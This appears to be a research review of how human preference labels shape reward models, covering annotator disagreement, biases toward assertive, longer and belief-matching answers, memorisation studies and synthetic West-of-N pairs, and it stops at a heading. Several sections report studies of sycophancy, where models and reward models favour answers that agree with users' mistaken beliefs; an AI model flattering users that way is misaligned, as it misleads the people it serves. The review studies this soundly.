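Two people who compare the same answers typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with a reference range of 60% to 75%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people who relabelled human-verified pairs without AI tools matched the original labels 76% to 81% of the time. Explicit criteria may improve agreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students judged each pair against a written criterion and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also discarded 15% of the samples because they couldn't reach a consensus.

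People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. They chose it again in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called it only slightly better, and in 74% of the other 46. The sample is small, so the 68% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The answers also differed in how they used an assistant's memory of the user, which may be harder to judge than most differences between answers.

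An agreement rate alone can't show whether annotators are accurate or share a bias. Suppose a person has a settled preference on every pair and records it correctly 80% of the time. If they label the same pairs twice and their errors are independent, the two sets of labels will match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. By the same reasoning, two annotators with identical preferences who agree on 80% of pairs each record them correctly about 89% of the time. But if both answers in every pair were equally good, and each annotator picked the longer one 80% of the time, any two annotators would also agree on 68% of pairs.

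### Confident mistakes

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early example of a shared bias. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 answers, most of them from language models, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another group checked the answers for ten types of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, much more than factual errors or misreporting the user's material.

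The researchers tested whether annotators could identify factual errors when asked about them directly. They had models write answers under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 answers themselves. The table excludes refusals.

| Style of answer | Share with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with factual errors, according to the researchers |
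|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in exactly the wrong order, although they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers' error rates are rough because they come from at most 60 answers per style. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, crowdworkers marked errors in assertive answers about a tenth as often as the researchers did.

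As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these answers lower over 97% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the bias in their labels very well. But they also marked the answers as less factual, even though a statement is just as true under the wrong prompt. Their general impression of an answer seems to have influenced how they judged its details. Replacing "which is better?" with narrower questions may therefore leave some of the bias.

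Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that annotators reward assertiveness, since good answers may sound more confident.

### A taste for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for biases in existing labels. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as politeness, truthfulness and fit with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model to the human labels:

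P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight annotators appear to give that feature. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, although sounding authoritative was sometimes a better one. Annotators were also more likely to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but a 56% preference on one pair can become a much stronger tendency in a trained policy.

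Because the model holds truthfulness fixed, this result describes a preference between answers that GPT-4 rated equally truthful. In many conversations, an answer that fits the user's views may be more useful, so Sharma and colleagues also tested agreement against truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they showed five crowdworkers one answer that endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions.

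This test was harder than ordinary labelling in some ways. The crowdworkers couldn't look anything up, and the researchers had used a reward model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 answers that agreed with the mistake. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's mistake, and people who believed it themselves might have favoured agreement more.

### Labels without a preference behind them

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some labels don't record a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. The paper calls such an answer a non-attitude. It distinguishes non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out, and from measurement artifacts, such as an answer from someone who misread the task.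 It counts only the remaining labels as genuine preferences.

The diagnostics all check whether a person's answers are consistent. Repeating an item later can expose non-attitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Swapping the order of the two responses tests for carelessness, and comparing the person's answers on related items shows whether they have a coherent position.

The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for identical answers differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.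 These proportions apply only to labels already known to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, overall, 20% of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM had inconsistent scores. This probably overstates the problem, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer both times, and a person can reasonably score different answers differently.

A test of whether rewording changes people's ratings used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases, ranging from 5% to 24% across the three pairs. One person rated two requests for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. A single researcher decided which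 prompts were equivalent.

The headline result concerns the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings

The researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much. To get the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Using only the consistent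 half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure seems to add these two counts together.

Changing 11% of verdicts is still a lot, but the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. The consistency measure compares ratings of different prompts, and PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and serious ones. A person who rates everything about privacy at 80 will therefore look more consistent than one who separates minor intrusions from stalking. Filtering might favour people who judge by topic rather than severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

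### When working conditions affect everyone

Checking whether annotators contradict themselves can miss a bias that affects every annotator steadily. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful work could cause such a bias, because annotators who spend months reading distressing material might come to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fraction f of the labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the overall preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, a 50% preference becomes 53%.

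Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For N annotators in groups of n, with a correlation of ρ between colleagues' labels, the number of independent annotators is effectively

N / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

A thousand annotators in groups of 200, with a within-group correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it. Agreement checks won't reveal the bias, because people in the same state tend to agree with each other.

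Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations and did not measure them in preference annotators. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation. The most direct of their five predictions is that the more distressing content annotators see, the more they prefer comforting answers. Testing this would require companies' private records. They plan a pilot on three versions of an open model, Tülu 3, but it would check only whether their measures of comforting language work. The effect on preference labels is therefore still a hypothesis, although the point about agreement checks applies to any shared bias, including trust in assertive answers.

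### Tracing errors back to labels

A developer who knows that annotators have a bias still has to find the affected labels. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do this by estimating how each training label affects a reward model's errors on a small, trusted validation set. Retraining the model without each label in turn would be far too expensive. An influence function approximates the effect from a single trained model:

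influence of label i = −(gradient of validation loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of loss on label i)

The last term is the gradient of the loss on label i with respect to the model's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ estimates how the weights would change if label i counted more in training, and the first term shows whether that change would raise or lower the validation loss. A positive influence means that counting the label more would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a language model, so the researchers approximate it and compress the gradients.

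Min and colleagues tested the method by planting biased labels among 15,000 pairs from HH. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. The validation sets contained pairs in which the better answer was concise or free of sycophancy. A randomly chosen flipped label had a higher influence score than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with about 60% for other statistical detectors and 50% for chance. The method also outperformed GPT-4o, which read each pair and picked the more helpful answer.

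The researchers had people review the 100 original HH labels that influence scores ranked as most harmful on the concise validation set. The reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100 labels, 13 were wrong. Influence scores are therefore a good way to choose which labels to review, but automatically flipping all the suspicious ones would spoil nearly as many as it fixed.

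Fifty validation pairs were enough for the method to work, but the pairs had to resemble the training data. With validation pairs from HelpSteer2, the success rate for length fell from 80% to 62%. The choice of pairs also determines what counts as an error. If the preferred answer in every validation pair is concise, labels that favour longer answers will tend to look harmful even when the extra detail is useful.

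### Noise or different values

Removing suspicious labels can also remove honest opinions. Li and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise because, in their data, it is partly related to annotators' backgrounds. People with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while men and more educated or liberal people rated them as less harmful. Zhang and colleagues similarly traced most disagreements in the datasets they studied to vague prompts and different style preferences.

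Common ways of cleaning data can nearly erase a minority view. Suppose 20% of people firmly prefer answer B. If a developer takes the majority vote of five random annotators, B wins only 6% of the time. If the developer also discards pairs on which fewer than four of the five agree, B wins less than 1% of the remaining pairs.

The annotator traits that Li and colleagues recorded explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, which suggests that the differences between groups are small. They argue that most of the variance comes from the prompts, which range from harmless to extreme, so no personal trait could explain much of the total. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement on a given prompt reflects values.

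Ghafouri and colleagues reply that some disagreement doesn't reflect values, and that a reward model personalised to someone's random scores for "Hello" would learn nothing about that person. They also found that demographic traits barely predict inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators shouldn't single out any demographic group. Filtering could still suppress an opinion, since the annotators it would remove from PluriHarms are the more permissive ones.

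Some apparent differences in values may also come from unclear instructions. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so repeating a question won't reveal the misunderstanding, but a clearer question might remove it.

Others argue that better statistics can handle all of these problems, for example by giving each annotator separate parameters in the Bradley-Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models can help, but argue that labels that don't reflect a preference should be dropped, and that questions should be improved when the labels depend on wording. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't.

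There is some evidence that annotators disagree both because of random error and because their values differ. If people reverse 32% of their own choices, as in the small memory study, two people with identical values would disagree about that often too. A disagreement rate of 20% to 40% is therefore weak evidence of different values. But a vague prompt can make one person's choices inconsistent and also lead people who interpret it differently to disagree, so random error and real disagreement may well occur on the same pairs. When annotators miss a factual error because the response sounds confident, they are making a mistake rather than expressing a minority value.

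Developers could better distinguish unpopular preferences from mistakes by showing annotators some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, which at the low end adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. An annotator who makes the same unpopular choice both times probably holds that preference. But with 20 repeated pairs per person, an individual's consistency rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the results are more reliable for assessing a whole dataset than for deciding which annotators to exclude.

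## What trained reward models memorise, and how they do on unseen data

A reward model trained on human labels could learn the annotators' random errors, their shared biases or real differences in their tastes. To find out which, researchers can train the same model many times, leaving out different labels each time, and see which predictions change.

### Training with and without a pair

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, did this with two datasets of human choices. For each preference pair they estimated its counterfactual memorisation:

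average P(labelled winner) when the pair is in the training data − average P(labelled winner) when it is not

P is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the labelled winner. Suppose P averages 0.9 for reward models that trained on a pair and 0.6 for those that didn't. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is then 0.3. If all the reward models get a pair right, the difference is close to zero, because they can predict the label without having seen it. It is also close to zero if they all get the pair wrong, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

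One dataset, PRISM, had 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, who rated answers from 1 to 100. Twenty-one language models wrote the opening answers in its conversations. The other dataset, the English part of Community Alignment, had 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers each time. A single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all of those answers.

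The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset. They trained each model on a different subset and left each person's choices out of five subsets. Splitting the data by person stops a reward model from learning a left-out person's tastes from their other choices.

Each reward model started from Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and went through the data three times. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after the first pass, but the researchers continued training to bring out memorisation. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. These drops are small compared with the 28% to 35% of held-out pairs that the models got wrong even at their best. Noisy labels, differences between people and the small size of the models probably explain much of that error.

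Strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what they had in common, the researchers described each answer with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' information about the users and the answering models. They then trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from these features, and used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate each feature's contribution. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment.

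### Clear preferences

How strongly the user preferred the winning answer was among the best predictors of memorisation. On PRISM, this is the difference between the two answers' ratings. After training on a pair with a large difference, reward models gave the winner a very high probability, but on held-out pairs the difference hardly mattered unless it was extreme. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated strength from how consistently different users chose the same answer, and found a similar pattern.

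Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. In their view, a good reward model would handle obvious pairs with general rules and memorise only the subtle or controversial ones. They suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the score gap widens, even on easy pairs.

Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method. The loss on PRISM included a term, taken from Meta's Llama 2, based on the difference in ratings. Meta's developers found that this term improves performance on clear-cut pairs and worsens it on pairs of similar responses. But the loss on Community Alignment had no such term, so the term can't be the whole explanation.

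It is also doubtful that memorising close calls would be better. In the small study of repeated judgements, people who had called an answer slightly better chose it again only 59% of the time, so a reward model that memorised such labels would often be memorising choices made by chance. The results on held-out pairs are more worrying, because they suggest that the reward models had not learned what makes people strongly prefer an answer.

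### Traces of how a dataset was made

On PRISM, the identity of the answering model predicted memorisation better than any other group of features. The reward models were not given these models' names, so they must have picked up differences in style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models much as users did. When an unpopular model's answer beat a popular model's, predictions were much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. The reward models had apparently learned to favour certain models' styles and then memorised the exceptions.

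Recognising which model wrote an answer helps a reward model on PRISM, because people like some models' answers more. It doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where a single policy writes all the answers. When the same model had written both answers in a PRISM pair, the reward models did worse, especially on pairs they had trained on. Two answers from the same model are also more alike, which may explain some of the drop. Adding more prompts with answers from the same 21 models would probably not remove this shortcut, but adding answers from other models might.

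On Community Alignment, the reward models had particular trouble predicting the held-out choices of people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and others in their English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators had aimed at less educated people. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised an artefact of how the dataset was made.

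The data don't really support that conclusion over a simpler one. The second wave consisted almost entirely of less educated people, who may have different preferences from the majority. If so, the reward models failed to learn a minority's preferences, and more labels from that minority would help.

### Length and compliance

Length and complexity mattered about twice as much for predictions on held-out pairs as on training pairs, the opposite pattern to strength of preference. The reward models did well on held-out pairs when the winner was longer and more complex than the loser, and badly when it was shorter. Training on a pair with a shorter winner largely corrected the error for that pair. On PRISM, the reward models also tended to predict that answers complying with the request would win, and had to memorise the cases where a refusal won.

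The researchers got similar results with a method that doesn't need a predefined list of features. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representation into a small number of components, and had GPT-5 describe each component. On PRISM, the preferred responses in strongly memorised pairs were often very brief, sometimes a single word. Pairs with middling probabilities in both conditions often concerned political controversies, where users could reasonably want different answers. The differences on Community Alignment were harder to interpret.

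Sycophancy contributed little on either dataset. The reward models were worse at predicting held-out winners that accepted the user's framing without question, so they had not learned a general preference for such answers. In HH, by contrast, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of a human label. A bias in one preference dataset may therefore be weak or absent in another.

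The results for length are good evidence that the reward models rely on length, but not that they rely on it too much. Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results, and those for compliance, as overgeneralisation, but almost any general rule will matter more on held-out pairs, because a reward model can reproduce a memorised label without the rule. Even a reward model that had learned to prefer accurate answers would have to memorise the pairs in which annotators chose an inaccurate one. Testing whether reward models rely too much on length requires pairs in which length changes but quality doesn't, which developers can make synthetically.

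The study has other limits. The researchers repeated a smaller version on PRISM with a model of 3 billion weights and got very similar results, but this is weak evidence about reward models with more than 10 billion. They adjusted only about 2% of the weights, which usually causes less memorisation than training all of them. Each held-out average comes from only five reward models, and the feature analysis finds associations rather than causes. All the labels came from people. AI labels might weaken some of these shortcuts, or strengthen them if the AI judge uses the same ones, but the researchers leave that question to future work.

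### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

The memorisation study held out people but kept the same datasets, so benchmarks with new prompts are a harder test. Verhoeven and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 as evidence that reward models do much worse when a benchmark leaves out prompts similar to their training data. Leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but unfamiliar prompts are only one possible reason.

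For one thing, the right answer now has to outscore three wrong ones instead of one. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer higher in 90% of pairwise comparisons. If the three comparisons were independent, the right answer would win all of them 73% of the time. In practice they aren't independent, since a right answer with a high score tends to win all three, so the change in format probably lowers accuracy by less than 17 points.

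The new benchmark also covers harder skills, such as checking whether an answer avoids the letter u as instructed. The top reward model, Skywork's Llama-based one, scored 98% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones and 97% on safety, but only 66% on precise instructions, where most other leading models scored below 55%. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with twenty common tests of language models, but not with the data used to train reward models. RewardBench 2 is therefore a good test on mostly new prompts, but we can't tell from the size of the drop how much the newness of the prompts matters.

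Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models on two public collections of preference pairs. One collection helped more with safety and staying on topic, the other with factual accuracy. Training on both gave a better average score than training on either alone, for every base model they tried. The combined set was larger, but the collections' different strengths suggest that variety helped as well as size.

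*RMGAP*, with its four styles of answer and a prompt to suit each, tests more directly whether a reward model uses the prompt. On its 1,097 sets of four answers, a reward model that ignored the prompt would pick the right one 25% of the time. The best of the 24 reward models tested was Qwen3-235B, a large general-purpose language model prompted to rank the four answers, which scored 49.27%. Skywork's Qwen-based reward model, with only 8 billion weights, scored 49.16%. A reward model could reach that score by following the prompt in just under a third of cases and guessing in the rest. The number of options matters here too, as the Skywork model's score is 21 points below its pairwise accuracy.

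Rewording the prompt often changed how the models ranked the answers. Given three versions of a prompt that all asked for the same thing, the Skywork model ranked the four answers identically 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, which is larger but was no more accurate, did so only 16% of the time.

Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers in *RMGAP*, although people inspected a fifth of the items. *RMGAP* acknowledges that rankings might change with text written by people. A low score suggests that reward models often favour a default style when the prompt asks for another, much as the PRISM models relied on length. It doesn't mean that a reward model would prefer a wrong answer to a right one, because the benchmark varies only style.

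### Two kinds of reward model from the same data

Performance on new data also depends on how a developer turns the labels into scores. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit scores with those of a separate, explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs. They trained three language models (2 to 7 billion weights) on one dataset at a time and tested them on that dataset and on others.

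On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model did better than the implicit score in 52% of comparisons, so the two were about equal. On other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90% of comparisons. Across five settings with different prompts, answers or both, the implicit score was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

The gap also affects pseudo-labels. Lin and colleagues trained a small policy with DPO, had it write new answers, labelled them with either the explicit or the implicit reward model, and trained the policy again on those labels. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, started at 10.1%. After two rounds, it rose to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's. Both reward models were trained on the same original pairs, so the difference came from how well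 each one generalised.

One suggested explanation was that DPO has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests this with a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. After training, the implicit score picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit reward model, although the policy could not produce any correct routes.

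The paper instead traces the gap to wording. An explicit reward model calculates its score from the language model's final internal state, h. If training adjusts only the last layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of a new answer by approximately

η × g × ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here η is the size of the step, g is the probability the reward model currently gives to the wrong outcome, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, which is larger when two states are more alike. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar internal states, so the step usually raises the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer too.

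DPO's implicit score depends on the probability of each word. Making "Yes, I agree" more likely can make "Absolutely, that's right" less likely, because the possible next words share a total probability of 1. In an experiment with four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit one both learned to prefer agreement and ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrased answers, the explicit model was still right every time, while the implicit one was right only 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had moved the paraphrases' scores in the wrong direction.

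The result was milder with real preference data. After training on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences, explicit reward models usually did better than DPO's implicit scores when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On maths and code, the implicit scores did about as well or better. DPO therefore seems prone to overfitting the wording of its training answers, but not necessarily worse at unfamiliar subjects. It might benefit more from pairs that reword the same content than from pairs on new topics.

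### Better generalisation without new data

A developer can also improve performance on new prompts by changing how the reward model trains, which is an alternative to using synthetic data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) note that the layer that produces the score begins with random weights, and that training it can distort the useful internal states that the language model learned from large amounts of text.

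The remedy is to keep the language model's original output layer, which predicts words, alongside the scoring layer and train both from the same internal states:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text-generation loss

The constant α sets the balance. In the simplest version, which was also the most reliable, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability. The internal states must therefore remain useful for writing text, which limits how far they can adapt to chance patterns in the preference labels. This method, called hidden-state regularisation, uses only the preference pairs the developer already has.

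Yang and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion weights on 40,000 or 400,000 preference pairs from a large public collection. The table shows the models' accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection and on two other preference sets, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench.

| Training pairs | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
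| 40,000 | Regularised | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Standard | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With standard training, using ten times as many pairs improved accuracy on the two outside tests by 3.1 and 2.1 points. Regularisation improved it by 8.4 and 3.9 points with only the original 40,000 pairs. A three-point gain from adding several hundred thousand synthetic pairs to a standard reward model's training data may therefore be smaller than the gain from changing the loss.

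Other remedies did less well or required more training. Freezing the language model and training only the scoring layer gave the lowest accuracy with 400,000 pairs, so the internal states need to adapt. Averaging three reward models came close to regularisation with 400,000 pairs and slightly beat it on MT-Bench, but it requires training all three. The gain from regularisation was smaller for a stronger reward model, which had 8 billion weights and was trained on one of the largest open preference datasets. Its score on the original RewardBench rose from 84.7 to 87.0.

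Regularisation also helped in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues used a larger reward model to label 20,000 pairs for training smaller ones, and treated its scores as the truth. Those scores soon began to fall for policies trained against standard reward models, but kept rising for policies trained against regularised ones. The advantage remained when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

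They flipped those labels at random, however, which tests resistance to noise, not bias. The larger reward model had also learned from the same public collection, so any bias in that collection was treated as correct. Some evidence suggests that regularisation does little about shortcuts. On the original RewardBench's section of trick questions, where the worse answer often looks appealing, regularisation with 400,000 pairs raised the 2-billion-weight model's accuracy only from 38% to 42%, so it still chose the wrong answer more often than not.

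Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, get more out of preference data by first using it without the labels. Their model learns to write both answers to a prompt, with no indication of which is better. It then learns from the labels to name the better answer as A or B. The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. For a score gap in favour of the labelled winner, the loss becomes

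−log σ(gap) + 0.1 × gap

This loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the predicted probability is 90%, so a single vote can no longer push the gap towards infinity. Yang and colleagues found that label smoothing didn't reliably help ordinary reward models, but Wang and colleagues report that it was critical for theirs.

Both stages used the same 400,000 pairs. On the original RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model trained on that data. It scored 5.1 points higher than a model that also named the better answer but had neither the first stage nor the smoothing. About half of the 11.0-point gain therefore came from switching to a model that names the better answer.

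The first stage needs only prompts and answers, which a language model can generate easily. Some of the benefit of synthetic preference data might likewise come from training on more answers rather than from the AI labels. An experiment could test this by training a second reward model on the same synthetic answers without their labels.

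## Experiments that add model-generated pairs to human labels

Pseudo-labels and labels by construction let developers add synthetic pairs to human-labelled data without collecting more human judgements. The added pairs can cover prompts and answers that the human data lacks, so they may well help the reward model on unseen prompts. But most of these experiments test the reward model on labels from the annotators who labelled the training data, which makes it hard to detect any bias the model inherited from them.

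### Keeping the best and worst of 64 answers

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind at Google in *West-of-N* (2024), whose name combines best-of-N with worst-of-N. They tested it on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset with 64,000 human-labelled pairs of Reddit post summaries.

The researchers first trained a teacher model on half of the human labels to compare two answers to a prompt side by side and predict which one people would prefer. They kept only the prompts from the other half, and the policy generated 64 answers to each. The teacher then picked the best and worst answers through an elimination tournament. It compared the answers in random pairs, then compared winners with winners and losers with losers until one of each remained. This takes 94 comparisons per prompt, whereas comparing every pair would take 2,016.

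The researchers made a new preference pair with the best answer as the winner and the worst as the loser. Finally, they trained a student on an equal mix of human-labeled and new pairs. The student is an ordinary reward model that scores one answer at a time, as reinforcement learning requires.

The best and worst of 64 sampled answers usually differ much more in quality than two random answers, which are often about equally good. A simpler form of self-training would sample just two answers and have the teacher pick the better one, but the teacher makes many mistakes on pairs of similar quality.

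### When an extreme pair has the right label

Pace and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to trust these pairs. A label counts as correct here if annotators would agree with it. If the teacher's estimate of the share of annotators who prefer one answer to another is never off by more than ε, then the pair it is most certain about is labeled correctly with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

The proof compares that pair with one on which annotators are unanimous. The teacher must give the unanimous pair a probability of at least 1 − ε, and it gives the pair it labels most confidently at least as much. The true probability for the most confidently labelled pair is at most ε below the teacher's estimate, so it is at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.05, at least 90% of annotators would agree with the label.

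The proof implicitly assumes that the unanimous pair exists. If annotators would split 80 to 20 on the clearest pair, the guarantee falls to 0.8 − 2ε. The proof also assumes that the teacher can search every possible answer, but in practice it searches only 64. Therefore, 1 − 2ε is a limit the method can approach as N grows.

The teacher must also be accurate on every pair, which is a more demanding condition. A teacher that is almost perfect on 99% of pairs but off by 0.5 on the rest has an ε of 0.5, and the guarantee falls to zero. These rare errors matter because the method picks the pair with the highest estimate, and unusually high estimates are often overestimates. Even on average, the teacher for the summaries was far from perfect, agreeing with annotators on only 72.5% of held-out pairs.

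Even a perfect teacher model only predicts what annotators would choose, so it reproduces their biases. Suppose its score adds quality and a preference for length, with length affecting the score half as much as quality. Suppose also that quality and length are unrelated and normally distributed. If the teacher labels random pairs, the higher-quality answer wins 85% of the time and the longer one wins 65%. If it labels the highest- and lowest-scoring of 64 answers, the higher-quality answer wins almost every time, but the longer one wins about 95% of the time. Choosing extreme pairs therefore removes nearly all of the random error, but it also makes length alone predict nearly every label.

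### Compared with doubling the human labels

The table shows the results for summaries. The win rates compare the best of 64 answers, as chosen by each reward model, with a single answer from the starting policy. The two judges are GPT-4 and a small model that Pace and colleagues trained on the human labels in the test set.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out human labels | Win rate, judge trained on human labels | Win rate, GPT-4 |
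|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Half, plus AI labels on the other half's pairs | 71.1% | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| All the human labels | 71.6% | 89.7% | 73.7% |
| Half, plus West-of-N pairs | 72.5% | 90.4% | 75.0% |

Adding West-of-N pairs worked at least as well as doubling the human labels. Each win rate comes from about a thousand comparisons, so its margin of error is two to three points. The rise from 85.2% to 90.4% is clear, but the lead over the full set of human labels and the gain as judged by GPT-4 are not. The pattern was similar after reinforcement learning, where West-of-N raised the win rate from 82.2% to 85.1% with the first judge and from 69.2% to 70.9% with GPT-4. Plain self-training on two random answers per prompt lowered accuracy to 70.2%.

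The second and third rows use the same prompts and answers, so they differ only in the source of the label. Human labels were slightly more useful than those from PaLM 2, the language model used as the AI judge. The difference was much larger on the harmlessness part of HH, where the AI labels lowered the best-of-64 win rate from 70.1% to 60.8%, while the human labels raised it to 72.5%. West-of-N raised it to 73.3%.

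The comparison with human labels gives West-of-N an advantage, because its teacher reads both answers together, while ordinary reward models score one answer at a time. On the summaries, the teacher reached 72.5% accuracy when trained on half the human labels, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels reached 70.9%. The student also reached 72.5%, so it may have gained mostly by imitating a more accurate kind of model. A fairer comparison would also have trained a side-by-side teacher on the full set of human labels. Pace and colleagues report smaller gains with a teacher that scores one answer at a time.

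They also matched the number of pairs rather than the cost, whereas *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic data on a fixed budget.

### Better labels or more familiar answers

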